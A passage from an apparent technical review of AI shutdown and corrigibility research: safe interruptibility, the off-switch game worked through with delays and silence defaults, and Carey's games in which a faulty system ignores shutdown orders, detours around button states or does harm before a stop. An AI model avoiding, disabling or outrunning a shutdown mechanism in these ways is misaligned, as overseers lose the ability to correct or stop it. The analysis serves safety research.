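Even where the assumption holds, getting back to an earlier state can take a very long time, because the proofs require only that the number of steps be finite. The assumption also covers only what the model includes in a state. If a state records only a robot's position, a robot that has run someone over can return to its starting state even though the person is still injured.

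### When mistakes are permanent

Orseau and Armstrong acknowledge that agents in general environments can make mistakes they can't recover from, so their definition compares the two policies from the agent's actual history. They take this standard, called asymptotic optimality, from Lattimore and Hutter's *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011).

Suppose an agent earns 1 per step while a database exists and 0.1 per step, whatever it does, once it has deleted the database. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best available value is 10 before the deletion and 1 after it. After the deletion, the agent's own policy is also worth 1. The gap between the policy's value and the best available value is then zero, so the agent counts as optimal, and the comparison leaves out the 9 it lost by deleting the database.

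Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that an agent that walks into a "hell" state with no exit meets their definition, because from there the best policy does just as badly. They say the problem seems unavoidable for learning algorithms when some mistakes are permanent. Regret, another common measure, compares the agent with what was possible from the beginning, so it would count a loss of 0.9 for every step after the deletion. But Cohen and colleagues point out that agents designed to keep regret low in forgiving worlds also fall into traps in worlds that have them.

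As Lattimore and Hutter note, the weaker version of the definition, which averages the gap, allows infinitely many serious mistakes as long as they become rare enough. An agent that made one at every perfect-square step (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on) would make 1,000 in its first million steps and still meet the definition.

Orseau and Armstrong prove this weaker version for general environments. Their agent is idealised, and no computer could run it. It works from a list of every deterministic world that a computer program could describe, acts on the first one that fits its experience, and occasionally explores at random. In Lattimore and Hutter's original design, the agent started a burst of exploration at step t with probability 1/t. That would have required θ = 1 − 1/log(log t), which reaches 0.9 only at a step number with more than 9,500 digits. Orseau and Armstrong made exploration more frequent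 so that θ could follow the logarithmic schedule in the table. The modified agent starts about 1,000 bursts of exploration in its first million steps, compared with about 14 for the original.

The proof also relies on the stop button sometimes failing. If people press it at every step, the agent can rule out a wrong model of the world only during exploratory runs in which the button fails every time. The agent needs infinitely many of these runs, and they have to be long enough for it to distinguish one possible world from another.

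Cohen and colleagues consider agents that explore this thoroughly because they are asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, including random ones. They assume that the real environment offers no way to get near-maximal reward forever. If an agent meets the strong version of the definition, then with probability 1 any given event either happens eventually or becomes inaccessible. The agent must keep trying everything, because it can never rule out that one more attempt would pay off. For example, an agent that could erase the file store before anyone can react will either do so at some point or lose the opportunity, perhaps because someone has taken away its access. These agents have no interruption mechanism, so the theorem does not apply directly to agents that can be interrupted. But Orseau and Armstrong keep θ below 1 precisely so that such agents can continue to explore.

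One alternative is to let a trusted mentor do the exploring. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) design an agent that expects high rewards and treats anything unfamiliar as a possible disaster. It gives control to a mentor whenever its predicted value drops below a threshold, and also at random times, so that it can learn from the mentor's choices. They prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor, and that its own optimising policy does not trigger any sufficiently simple kind of unprecedented event before a mentor has.

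Here control passes to the mentor before the risky action, which is a better order than with a button. But the mentor has to act at the agent's pace. Under the paper's schedule, with a discount factor of 0.9, a random handover at step one million lasts about 23 steps. Such handovers put the mentor in charge about a fifth of the time. A person could manage that if the agent acted once every 2 seconds. If it acted 50 times a second, the mentor would have to be another program, which Ebtekar and Cohen allow.

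### Training first and interrupting afterwards

As Orseau and Armstrong point out, much of this trouble goes away if the agent finishes learning before anyone relies on the button. The optimal policy is safely interruptible under any schedule, so designers can train an agent until it converges and only then apply the interruption operator, the rule that mixes the agent's policy with the designers'. An agent with nothing left to learn doesn't need to explore, so θ can be 1, and a stop holds for as long as the signal is on.

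Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, study how interruptions affect a trained policy that steers a simulated drone through traffic. The drone is also interrupted at random during training, so the study does not isolate the effect of interruptions that begin only after training. For deployment, they set θ to 1 and add a termination function, which gives the probability that a supervisor hands back control after a given number of steps. Each override lasts until that happens.

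Conrad and colleagues show that an override can impair even a finished policy. The drone's network has a memory, which keeps updating during an override even though someone else is choosing the manoeuvres. In pairs of flights with identical starting conditions, one with an override and one without, overrides raised the risk of a collision after the drone regained control. The best of their redesigned networks, which receives a signal when a supervisor has replaced its last action, had 74% fewer collisions after interruptions than the standard one. Orseau and Armstrong's theorem covers an optimal policy, which by definition does as well as possible from whatever state the override leaves it in, but a policy that is good without being optimal can make mistakes after an override that it would not otherwise make.

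An agent that is trained first still has to explore and make mistakes during training, so it needs a simulator or a place where people can repair the damage. Some agents also never stop learning, which Orseau and Armstrong call "the real issue". *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes HIL-SERL, a method in which robots learn in the real world while people correct them, often at first and less as the robots improve. These corrections are training data that the robot is supposed to learn from. The paper recommends recording separately whether a person took over to prevent harm or to teach, since the same intervention could otherwise count as both.

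Training the agent first makes the button reliable but does not shorten the delay. With θ at 1, the file-deleting agent halts on the first step after the signal arrives and stays halted, but by then it has already deleted 550 files.

### Several agents learning at once

El Mhamdi and colleagues needed a different definition for groups of agents, because what is optimal for one agent depends on what the others do, and groups often never settle into an optimal pattern. Their definition, dynamic safe interruptibility, has two conditions. First, the agents must keep trying every action in every state under some sequence of θ values that rises to 1. Second, given the state, the action and the agents' current estimates, the way each agent updates its estimates must not depend on θ.

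Q-learning agents meet these conditions if they observe everyone's actions, but not if they see only their own. In the paper's example, two agents each choose 0 or 1 and get a reward of 1 if their choices match, and 0 otherwise. Interruptions push the first agent towards 0 and the second towards 1. How often the first agent is rewarded for choosing 0 then depends on θ, which sets how often the second obeys its interruptions, so θ affects what the first agent learns. The remedy is to tell every agent whenever any of them is interrupted, and to have them all leave that step out of their learning.

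None of this eases the timing problem. El Mhamdi and colleagues keep the assumption that every state is reachable from every other, and θ still only tends to 1. Their logarithmic schedule is the same as for one agent. Their visit-based schedule, as printed, uses the m-th root of n for m agents. This looks like a slip, since the chance of joint exploration would then fall as 1/n<sup>2</sup>, too fast for the proof to work. The 2m-th root would work and matches the original schedule when m is 1. With that root and two agents, θ would reach 0.9 after 10,000 visits and 0.99 after 100 million.

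Keeping agents stopped also gets harder when there are several, because each agent draws separately at every step whether the interruption takes effect. With θ at 0.99, the probability that ten agents all stay interrupted for 100 steps is 0.99<sup>1000</sup>, or about 0.00004. The remedy for agents that see only their own actions also requires every agent to learn of an interruption by the end of the step in which it happened, before any of them updates its estimates. At 50 steps a second, that allows a fiftieth of a second.

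## Waiting for the human in the off-switch game

In the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot chooses whether to give a person the chance to stop it, whereas in safe interruptibility a signal overrides whatever the agent was going to do. The theorem concerns whether the robot has a reason to give the person that chance. The robot chooses once, with the beliefs it already has, so the result does not depend on what happens in the long run.

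### The game

The robot wants to get the human as much utility as possible. It is considering an action, a, and does not know what the action is worth to the human. The human does know, but cannot write her utility function down for the robot. Call the unknown value U. The robot has a belief about U, in the form of a probability distribution, and it moves first. It has three options:

- Do a at once. This bypasses the human, for instance by disabling the off switch, and is worth U.
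- Switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- Tell the human that it would like to do a, and wait. The human then either switches the robot off or lets it go ahead.

| Robot's move | Human chooses "off" | Human chooses "go ahead" |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | U |
| Act at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

The human's choice makes a difference only in the first row. If π(U) is the probability that she lets an action worth U go ahead, the robot's incentive to wait is

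Δ = E[π(U) U] − max{E[U], 0}

where E means the average over the robot's belief. The first term is what waiting is worth. The second is the robot's best alternative, which is to act if it expects the action to be good and to switch itself off if it doesn't.

A rational human allows the action when U is at least 0 and otherwise stops it. Waiting then yields U or 0, whichever is larger, and the average of that is at least E[U] and at least 0. This gives Theorem 1: if the human is rational, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. If the robot expects the action to be good, Δ is the expected harm the human would prevent, which equals the probability that the action is bad times the average harm it does when it is bad.

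Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through an example from Stuart Russell in which a robot called Rob can book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth something between −40 and 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking outright is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, Alice says yes 60% of the time and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18 and Δ, the gain from asking, is 8. If Rob is more confident that the booking is good for Alice, with a range from −10 to 90, booking outright is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, so Δ is only 0.5.

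Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to a theorem that free information never makes a decision worse on average. In their game, the free information is Alice's answer, which shows Rob whether U is above or below zero. Neth explains that the standard proof, by Good in 1967, counts information as free only if getting it doesn't change which options are available or what they are worth. He also notes that a robot that defers gives up the option of going ahead after hearing "no". Losing that option matters when answers can be wrong. In the second hotel case, if Alice gives the wrong answer more than about 1.2% of the time, Rob does better by booking without asking.

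The calculations below mostly use a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 as the robot's belief. The robot expects the action to be good but sees a 16% chance that it is bad. Acting at once is worth 1. Waiting is worth the average of U over all cases, counting the bad ones as 0:

Φ(1) + φ(1) = 0.841 + 0.242 = 1.083

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a given point, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. So Δ is 0.083, a gain of about 8% over acting at once.

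### What the game assumes about time

The robot "waits" for the human's response, and that is the only reference to time in the game. The payoffs depend on five assumptions about what happens during the wait:

1. The action does not begin before the human decides. This is why "off" is worth exactly 0.
2. The human always answers. The payoff table has no column for silence.
3. The answer costs no time. An approved action is worth U, the same as an immediate one.
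4. The world stands still. The action is still available after the answer, and its value has not changed.
5. There is a single round, so the robot has nothing to gain later by staying switched on.

Under the first assumption, the intervention window does not open until the human has said yes, so no stop delay can be too long. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not relax any of the five assumptions. The calculations below, which are not theirs, need only the formula for Δ and, except where stated, the assumption that the human is rational.

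The robot's incentive to wait also depends on assumptions that have little to do with time. It can disappear if the robot's beliefs are wrong or if the robot and the human see different things. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that acting without asking is sometimes the robot's best choice, even when the human is rational.

### When waiting has a price

Suppose that waiting reduces the robot's utility by c, whatever the human's answer. Waiting is then worth 1.083 − c, and the robot acts at once if c is more than 0.083. A less certain robot will accept a larger loss. With a standard deviation of 2, waiting is worth 1.396 − c, and the robot acts at once only if c is more than about 0.396.

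If the robot values an outcome k steps away at γ<sup>k</sup> times its full value, where γ is the discount factor, then waiting k steps is worth 1.083 × γ<sup>k</sup>. With γ = 0.99, this is greater than 1 for waits of up to 7 steps.

| Standard deviation | Chance that the action is bad | Highest cost the robot will pay to wait | Longest wait with γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 0.004 | none |
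| 1 | 16% | 0.083 | 7 steps |
| 2 | 31% | 0.396 | 33 steps |

A robot that acts once every 2 seconds would therefore wait 14 seconds for an answer, which is long enough for a person to answer a simple question. A robot that acts 50 times a second would wait 0.14 seconds, less than most people need to press a button they are already looking at. To wait 10 seconds, the fast robot would need a γ of about 0.99984. Designers could avoid this by discounting per second instead of per step, but they would then have to decide how much value is lost with each second the robot waits.

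A robot that skips the question for this reason is not defying the human, who is also better off on average if asking really does reduce the payoff and the robot's belief is sound. But the action still has a 16% chance of being bad, and nobody checks it. The limit also depends only on the average harm, so a rare disaster may barely affect it. If an action is worth −50 in one case out of 1,000 and +1 in all the others, Δ is 0.05. If asking reduces the payoff by 0.06, the robot will ask about the first action but not about this one.

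Changes in the world have a similar effect. Suppose the hotel may sell out while Alice is thinking. In the first version of the example, Rob should still ask if the chance of losing the room is below 44%. In the second version, a chance of just over 1.2% is enough to make Rob book without asking.

Designers might try to reduce the cost by demanding quick answers, but people in a hurry probably make more mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a human who errs mostly when little is at stake. She lets an action worth U go ahead with probability

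π(U) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−U/β</sup>)

When β is close to 0, the human is nearly always right, and when β is very large, she is guessing. The paper plots the boundary at which waiting stops being worthwhile. For a normal belief with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the boundary is β = σ²/(2|μ|), where the gain from correct interventions and the loss from mistaken ones cancel. With a mean and standard deviation of 1, the boundary is at β = 0.5, where the human wrongly stops an action worth 1 about 12% of the time. If a two-second deadline makes her less reliable than that, the robot has no reason to ask, even when there is no penalty for asking. The paper's extreme example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the toddler an off switch.

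Making a robot less certain also makes it more patient. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot more uncertain than the evidence warranted produced less value for the human, and that the loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from.

### When the answer may not come

Suppose again that waiting has no penalty, but that the human answers in time only with probability q. The designers then have to decide how the agent should interpret the lack of a timely answer.

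If silence means "go ahead", waiting is worth 1.083 when the human answers and 1 when she doesn't. The robot's incentive to wait is therefore qΔ, which is positive for any q above zero. Theorem 1 is robust in this respect, since the robot asks even if it rarely gets an answer. But the human stops only a share q of the bad actions, so with q at 0.1, 90% of them go ahead even though the robot always asks.

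If silence means "stop", waiting is worth 1.083 × q, since the robot does nothing when nobody answers. This is better than acting at once only if q is above 1/1.083, or about 0.923. A stop caused by silence carries no information about the action. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the same point about lightning, which might also switch the robot off. Lightning strikes whether or not the action is good, so a robot gains nothing by exposing itself to it.

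| Chance of an answer in time | Incentive to wait if silence means "go ahead" | Share of bad actions the human stops | Incentive to wait if silence means "stop" | Share of bad actions that stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 100% | 0.083 | 100% |
| 0.95 | 0.079 | 95% | 0.029 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 0.075 | 90% | −0.025 | none |
| 0.5 | 0.042 | 50% | −0.458 | none |
| 0.1 | 0.008 | 10% | −0.892 | none |

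When the incentive is negative, the robot bypasses the human, so treating silence as "stop" prevents nothing, even though it looks like the more cautious default. This depends on the robot being free to bypass the human. If something outside the robot holds every action until a person answers, the same default prevents all the bad actions at any value of q, but it also prevents good actions that nobody got round to approving.

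The results for the two defaults reverse when the robot expects the action to be bad, say with a mean of −1. If silence means "stop", the robot's incentive to ask is 0.083 × q, so it always asks. If silence means "go ahead", it asks only when q is above 0.923 and otherwise switches itself off.

A robot that gets no answer could also ask again or ask somebody else. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2011) describes Electric Elves, a system of software assistants from around 2000. Researchers at the University of Southern California used it for more than six months, during which it made many thousands of decisions about when to act and when to hand over control. An agent often transferred control several times to cope with problems such as a user not responding. In the off-switch game, if each of two people independently answers in time with probability 0.8, the chance that at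 least one does is 0.96. That is enough for the robot to wait even when silence means "stop", but its incentive to wait is only 0.04, which must outweigh any loss from the extra time.

### When the action starts before the answer

A person who presses an off switch is usually stopping something that has already begun. Suppose the robot starts the action at once and leaves the switch working. If the action is good, the human lets it finish. If it is bad, she stops it, but a fraction f of its effect has already occurred and remains.

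The robot now expects 1.083 − 0.083f, compared with 1 if it had disabled the switch. The difference, (1 − f)Δ, is its incentive to leave the switch working.

The file-deleting agent had removed 55% of the files when it stopped after 11 seconds, so f is 0.55 and the incentive falls from 0.083 to 0.037. At 25 files a second instead of 50, f would be 0.275 and the incentive 0.060. At about 91 files a second or more, the agent finishes before the stop takes effect, so f is 1 and the incentive is zero. A faster agent therefore does more damage before the stop and has less reason to keep the switch working. At f = 1, it has no reason to disable the switch either. If disabling the switch takes any effort, the agent will leave it alone, but if a working switch is even slightly inconvenient, the agent does better without it.

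A late stop also gives the robot less reason to ask first. If waiting lowers the payoff by c, the robot compares 1.083 − c with the 1.037 it expects from starting at once with the switch on, so it waits only if c is below fΔ, or 0.046. Without the late stop, it would have waited for any c up to 0.083. Adding an emergency stop to a system that asks for approval can therefore lead the robot to skip the approval and rely on the stop, which comes after more than half the harm. This is still the better choice for the human on average if the robot's estimates are right, but it may not be if they leave out part of the harm.

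### When the worst actions are the fastest

These calculations assume that lateness is unrelated to harm, because the cost c, the answer rate q and the fraction f are the same for every action, good or bad. This assumption is convenient but not very plausible for software, where erasing a disk can take less time than organizing its files.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, provide a way to drop this assumption. In their version, the human's chance of making a mistake can depend on whether the action is good or bad, and the robot can have any belief about U. They mention stock trading in milliseconds as a case where people can't process the data fast enough to decide well. Let p<sup>+</sup> and p<sup>−</sup> be the chances that the action is good or bad, e<sup>+</sup> and e<sup>−</sup> its average value in each case, and r<sup>+</sup>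 and r<sup>−</sup> the chances that the human decides correctly. The value of waiting is then

p<sup>+</sup>r<sup>+</sup>e<sup>+</sup> + p<sup>−</sup>(1 − r<sup>−</sup>)e<sup>−</sup>

This is the formula in their proof. The printed theorem has r<sup>−</sup> instead of 1 − r<sup>−</sup>, which must be a slip, because it would make waiting worth less the more reliably the human stopped bad actions.

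A missing answer works like a mistake in this formula. When silence means "go ahead", it is a mistake only if the action is bad, so the answer rate for good actions does not affect the incentive. Suppose the human answers in time for 99% of good actions and 10% of bad ones. The incentive is then 0.008, and 90% of bad actions get through. Her overall answer rate of about 85% would suggest an incentive of 0.071. When most proposals are harmless, the overall answer rate is a poor measure of safety.

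When silence means "stop", the only rate that matters is how often the human answers in time when the action is good. For the same human that rate is 99%, above the 92.3% the robot needs to have reason to wait, and every bad action is stopped. So if people tend to answer too late when an action is harmful, the choice of default can matter more than how quickly they answer on average.

The severity of the harm also matters. Suppose the human instantly stops every bad action except those worth less than −1, which finish before she can react. These make up about 14% of the bad actions but account for three-eighths of the expected harm, and the robot's incentive to keep the switch working falls from 0.083 to 0.052. A normal distribution makes extreme values rare. Under a belief that gave more weight to disasters, the few actions she failed to stop could account for nearly all the harm.

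### More than one round

Repeating the game causes problems even if the human always answers instantly and correctly. Suppose there are 50 rounds. In the first, the robot proposes an action and the human chooses "off". The robot learns that this action was bad, but it knows of another that is equally likely to be worth 1 or −1 each time. If it switches itself off, it gets 0. If it instead does nothing for the rest of the round and proposes the other action in the next, it has an even chance of earning 1 in each of the remaining 49 rounds, for an expected total of 24.5. The robot therefore has a strong reason not to carry out the "off" command if doing so is left to it.

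The problem arises because "off" has to mean both "don't do that" and "stop altogether". Adding a third answer, "not that, but carry on", solves it if the human is rational. She would choose that answer whenever the robot could still do something useful, so if she chooses "off" instead, the robot can conclude that it has nothing worthwhile left to do. Even without the third answer, the failure is fairly mild, because the robot stays on against her wishes but does not carry out the action she rejected.

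The burden of asking is harder to deal with, because it grows with the number of questions. If the file-deleting agent asked about each of its 1,000 files, and a person took 2 seconds over each answer, a 20-second job would take more than 33 minutes. The person is also unlikely to read the last few hundred of a thousand requests to confirm a deletion. An agent that counts the person's time against asking will therefore do some things without asking, and most users would probably want it to.

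Asking one question about the whole folder takes less time than asking about each file. Approval of such large steps protects people well against one big misunderstanding but hardly at all against many small, unrelated errors. Suppose the agent's belief about the value of deleting each file has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, as before. If its mistakes are unrelated, the total value of deleting all 1,000 files has a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of only about 32. The total is almost certainly positive, so a rational human will say yes, and the agent gains practically nothing by asking. On average, 159 of the deletions she approves are harmful. But if the agent may simply have the wrong folder, the files are good or bad to delete together. The standard deviation of the total is then 1,000, and asking the single question raises the expected value by 83.

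Long plans are also harder to judge than single actions. A person who is nearly always right about whether to delete one file may be much less reliable about a plan with forty steps, and a robot that accounts for this has less reason to ask her about the plan. Splitting the plan into small steps makes each one easier to judge, but the robot then has to wait for her answer at every step.

Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, build these costs into a game with many steps. At each step the agent chooses whether to act or ask, while the human simultaneously chooses whether to trust or oversee. The human can correct the proposed action or shut the agent down only if the agent asks and she oversees. If the agent asks and she trusts, the action goes ahead, so here too the lack of an objection counts as consent. If the agent acts without asking, she cannot override it, a restriction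 Overman and Bayati chose to represent settings where forcing an intervention is too costly or not feasible.

They prove that, under certain conditions on the two players' rewards, an agent that gains by switching from asking to acting in some state cannot make the human worse off by doing so. The simplest way to meet these conditions is to give both players the same reward, and they acknowledge that the result is then straightforward. In their experiments, the shared reward includes a penalty for unsafe actions and another each time the agent asks or the human oversees.

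In one test, an agent crosses a grid where lava has appeared on the routes it learned earlier. The simulated human can recognise danger but doesn't know the way, so her corrections are random safe moves. During training, the rate of safety violations fell from around 15% to zero, and the two players learned to ask and oversee about 28% of the time, mostly near the lava. The penalty was 50 for an unsafe move and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. Leaving aside the effect of detours, a check is therefore worthwhile if the chance of an unsafe move is above 0.4%. If the penalties for asking and overseeing were 5 each, the chance would have to be above 20%. The human's time enters the model only through these two penalties, which the designers set.

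Overman and Bayati also trained two language models, each with about 30 billion parameters, on 144 scenarios in which an assistant uses tools such as email and payment services. One model played the agent and the other played the human. This tests whether the two models can learn to coordinate, but it leaves out the time a person would need to read and answer a request. Overman and Bayati describe tests with real human overseers as important future work.

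*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also extends the off-switch game to many steps, partly to model gradual loss of control. But when the agent chooses to wait, the human still replies "on" or "off", as in the original game, and cannot stay silent.

### Approval before action

Much of this is not a criticism of the original paper. The game describes a robot that asks for approval before it acts, and for such a robot the first assumption is true by construction. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say they intended the model to be "as simple as possible" and compare it to the Prisoner's Dilemma, another heavily simplified model. They list a sequential version as future work. They thought earlier work had at best made machines indifferent to being stopped, and they wanted to know whether a machine could have a positive reason to let a person stop it. Including time in the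 model would have made the answer harder to see.

This is a good defence of the theorem, but the paper also makes wider claims. It opens with the problem of switching off a misbehaving system and quotes Alan Turing on "turning off the power at strategic moments". Someone who turns off the power is dealing with a machine that is already acting. In the payoff table, rejecting a proposal and cutting the power to a running machine are the same move, worth exactly 0, which is correct only if f is 0.

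Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also expect their qualitative results to hold in more complex settings, which is about half right for timing. A robot that expects its action to be good still has some reason to leave the switch alone when stops come late or the human doesn't answer, provided that silence means "go ahead" and a late stop still prevents some of the harm. It can lose that reason if waiting makes the action even modestly less valuable.

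Neth makes a related objection about misleading answers. The game was attractive because designers would not have to specify the robot's reward correctly, since the robot would defer to people anyway. But if answers can mislead, whether the robot defers depends on its prior belief, which is presumably just as hard to get right as the reward. In his example, a robot confident in its plan to stop climate change goes ahead without asking, even though the plan would turn the sky permanently orange.

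Slow answers cause the same difficulty, and it gets worse as the robot learns. Suppose each question lowers the robot's utility by 0.05. A robot whose belief has a standard deviation of 1 will ask. Once experience has narrowed that to 0.5, it will stop asking, though each of its actions still has a 2% chance of being bad. If it takes 50 actions a second, about one bad action will occur every second.

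## Carey's counterexamples and the states in which shutdown is possible

The robot in the off-switch game doesn't know what the human wants, but her true preferences are always among the possibilities it considers. Carey (2018), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, asks what happens when a programming error excludes them. The off-switch game is based on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a framework in which a robot tries to maximise a reward that only the human knows and learns about it from her actions. Carey describes small games in which a system with a faulty reward function ignores or evades a shutdown order. Although Carey does not discuss timing, the games also show how much a shutdown button's effectiveness depends on when the harm occurs.

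### A button that works only in some states

Carey starts from the supervision POMDP, a model introduced in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017). A POMDP is a Markov decision process in which part of the state is hidden from the agent. Here the hidden part is what the human wants, represented by a number θ that only she knows. At each time step, the human sees the state of the world and orders an action. The system sees the state and the order, then takes the action it judges best, which may not be the one she ordered. The reward depends on the state, the action and θ. In Carey's games, the system infers what it can about θ by assuming that she gives the best order more than 99% of the time and otherwise picks one at random.

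Carey's version, the supervision POMDP with imperfection, allows the system's reward function to differ from the human's without the system's beliefs reflecting the difference. It also marks some states as button states, the only states in which the human can order a shutdown or the system can shut down.

In every game, θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The system has a 90% chance of having the correct reward function and a 10% chance of having a faulty one, independently of θ. The harm occurs when the function is faulty and θ is 1, which happens in 5% of cases. For each game, Carey asks whether the human has any policy with a positive expected reward.

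### From no button to a hard-coded one

In the simplest game, which has no button, a safe action ends the game at once with a reward of 1. A risky action earns nothing at first and leads to a middle state, where the system's next action ends the game and earns 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. In the faulty function, a sign error changes this reward to 2 + 52θ, which is 2 or 54. A faulty system therefore always takes the risky action, whatever the human orders.

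The human does best by ordering the risky action when θ is 0 and the safe one when θ is 1. A sound system follows both orders. The table shows what she earns in each case. Its last column is for a later game in which the system must obey a shutdown order in the middle state.

| Case | Probability | Reward without a button | Reward with a hard-coded button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound system, θ = 0 | 45% | 2 | 2 |
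| Sound system, θ = 1 | 45% | 1 | 1 |
| Faulty system, θ = 0 | 5% | 2 | 2 |
| Faulty system, θ = 1 | 5% | −50 | 0 |
| Expected reward | | −1.05 | 1.45 |

Carey shows only that the game without a button has a negative value. The exact value is 0.9 + 0.45 + 0.1 − 2.5 = −1.05.

Carey then makes the middle state a button state but leaves the system to decide whether to obey. The faulty system expects 2 or 54 from carrying on and 0 from shutting down, so it carries on and the value stays at −1.05. In the off-switch game, the robot had reason to follow an order to stop because the order carried information about the action. Here, no value of θ would make shutdown the best choice under the faulty function, so the system treats the order as one of the human's rare mistakes.

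The result changes if the programmers hard-code the system to shut down whenever the human orders it to. In Carey's example, the human orders the safe action at the start, and then orders a shutdown if the system reaches the middle state anyway. Sound systems earn 1 and faulty ones earn 0, so the expected reward is 0.9. If she instead orders the risky action when θ is 0, the expected reward rises to 1.45.

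The difference between the figures matters more than the figures themselves. If fewer than about 5.9% of systems were faulty, the game would have a positive value even without a button. But a hard-coded button raises the game's value at any fault rate above zero, and raises it by 2.5 at Carey's rate of 10%.

In the next game, the system is still hard-coded to obey, but it can take a detour that skips the middle state and leads to the same final reward. A faulty system takes the detour because the human might order a shutdown by mistake. The probability of such a mistake is below 0.25%, because the human errs less than 1% of the time and each error is a random choice among four orders. The faulty system's expected reward is 28, so the detour gains it less than 0.07. The human still loses 50 whenever θ is 1, and the value of the game falls back to −1.05.

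### Two repairs by reward

Designers might try to remove the reason for the detour by rewarding the system for shutting down. Carey first considers a reward of 100, although shutdown is worth nothing to the human. The faulty system now goes to the button state and shuts down, but the sound one does too, so the human's expected reward is zero. A smaller reward doesn't work either. If it is above 2, a sound system prefers shutting down to anything else, and if it is below 2, a faulty system still prefers the detour.

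Carey's other repair is a form of utility indifference, the method that Soares and colleagues examined. It sets the reward for shutting down equal to the reward the system would expect to receive if it carried on from the button state. Once in that state, the system therefore loses no expected reward by shutting down.

However, this still lets the system decide whether to enter the button state, where the human can stop it. If the detour lowers the system's reward by 0.01, a faulty system goes there, and the policy worth 0.9 works again. If the detour raises its reward by 0.01, the system takes it, and the human's expected reward is negative whatever she does. Carey considers a small gain as realistic as a small loss, since the system might find another use for the button's parts. The same games can describe a system that removes its own ability to shut down, so the repair also fails to make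 a system preserve that ability in its successors.

The designers could instead make the system exactly indifferent between being shut down and avoiding it, but then its choice is often undefined. If it broke ties by deferring to the human, it would defer in every button state. Carey objects that this defeats the purpose of giving it any autonomy, and leaves the problem unsolved.

### When the loss comes first

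The hard-coded button works because the risky action does no harm until the system has passed through the button state. Suppose instead that the risky action earns 2 − 52θ immediately, and the system then arrives in the middle state with nothing left to gain or lose. The system still always obeys the button, but if it is faulty, with θ = 1, the human has already lost 50 by the time she can order a shutdown.

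The human can now do no better than −1.05 under any policy, which is the same as in the game without a button. A sound system gets her at most 2 when θ is 0 and at most 1 when θ is 1, while a faulty one takes the risky action whatever she says. Hard-coded obedience therefore adds nothing when the loss comes before the button state, although it added 2.5 when the loss came after.

If only a share f of the loss of 50 falls before the button state, the button keeps part of its value. The human's best policy is then worth 1.45 − 2.5f, which is positive as long as f is below 0.58. The file-deleting agent had done 55% of its damage when the stop took effect. With f at 0.55, the policy would be worth 0.075, and a slightly slower stop would make that value negative.

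One remedy is to make the start a button state too. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* assumes something similar in a model of agents that resist shutdown, where the off action works from any state. In the game with the early loss, the human could then order a shutdown at the start whenever θ is 1. This is worth 1, far better than −1.05 but less than the 1.45 she had when the loss came later. In that earlier game, a system that reached the middle state against orders showed that it was faulty, so she could stop the faulty systems and leave the sound ones running. At the start she has no such evidence, so to prevent the harm she has to give up the work of nine sound systems for every faulty one she stops.

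Even this depends on the human always being able to speak before the system acts, as she can in Carey's model. If a real person's order about a danger arrives 100 steps late, the states the system passes through in the meantime are not really button states, even if the button works in all of them. Carey defines button states by whether the shutdown action is available, but preventing harm also depends on whether anyone can use it in time.

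Carey recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough for programmers to verify, that would work even if the rest of the system contained serious errors. The module should be able to override the system's actions, and the system should have a small incentive to keep it and none to remove, damage or ignore it. This is good advice for Carey's problem of whether a faulty system will let itself be shut down. But in the game with the early loss, a system could meet all of these requirements and the human could still lose 50.

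### Avoiding the button and outrunning it

A system that takes the detour and a system that does its harm before it reaches the button can look alike from outside, because in both cases the human suffers the loss and the button doesn't help. But the first system is responding to the button, since the detour would have no advantage without it. The second would act the same way without a button, and it obeys the shutdown order when it comes.

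The two systems need different remedies. The faulty system in Carey's game gains less than 0.07 by taking the detour, so a penalty of 0.07 on the detour would be enough to send it through the button state. If it were certain that the human would press the button, the penalty would have to be about 28. No penalty for avoiding the button would affect a system that merely acts before the human can press it, since that system isn't avoiding anything. For that system, designers would have to delay the loss or let the human intervene before the first risky action.

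To test whether a system is trying to avoid shutdown or is just too fast to stop in time, engineers could disconnect the button, tell the system, and see whether its behaviour changes. The result might be mixed, because an agent can also become fast in order to avoid being stopped. The delivery robot trained with Sarsa learned to take the rough route for this reason. But speed alone is poor evidence of a motive to resist shutdown, and an agent without that motive may be just as hard to stop in time.

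### Obedience that expires

People make mistakes, and a robot that follows every order can do no better than the person giving the orders. Milli and colleagues prove that always obeying is the best policy only if the human is perfectly rational. But they accept that a robot's model of human preferences will almost certainly be wrong in some way, so they propose a safeguard called policy mixing.

Under policy mixing, the robot obeys with a probability that falls towards zero over the rounds, and otherwise follows its own judgement. In the tested version, it obeys every order for the first B rounds. After each order, it also estimates the human's preferences from that order alone and checks whether it would have chosen the same action. A robot with a good model should almost always agree, because its method picks the preferences that best explain the order. If it disagrees too often, it concludes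 that its model is missing something and obeys from then on. Otherwise, it starts to act on its own estimate.

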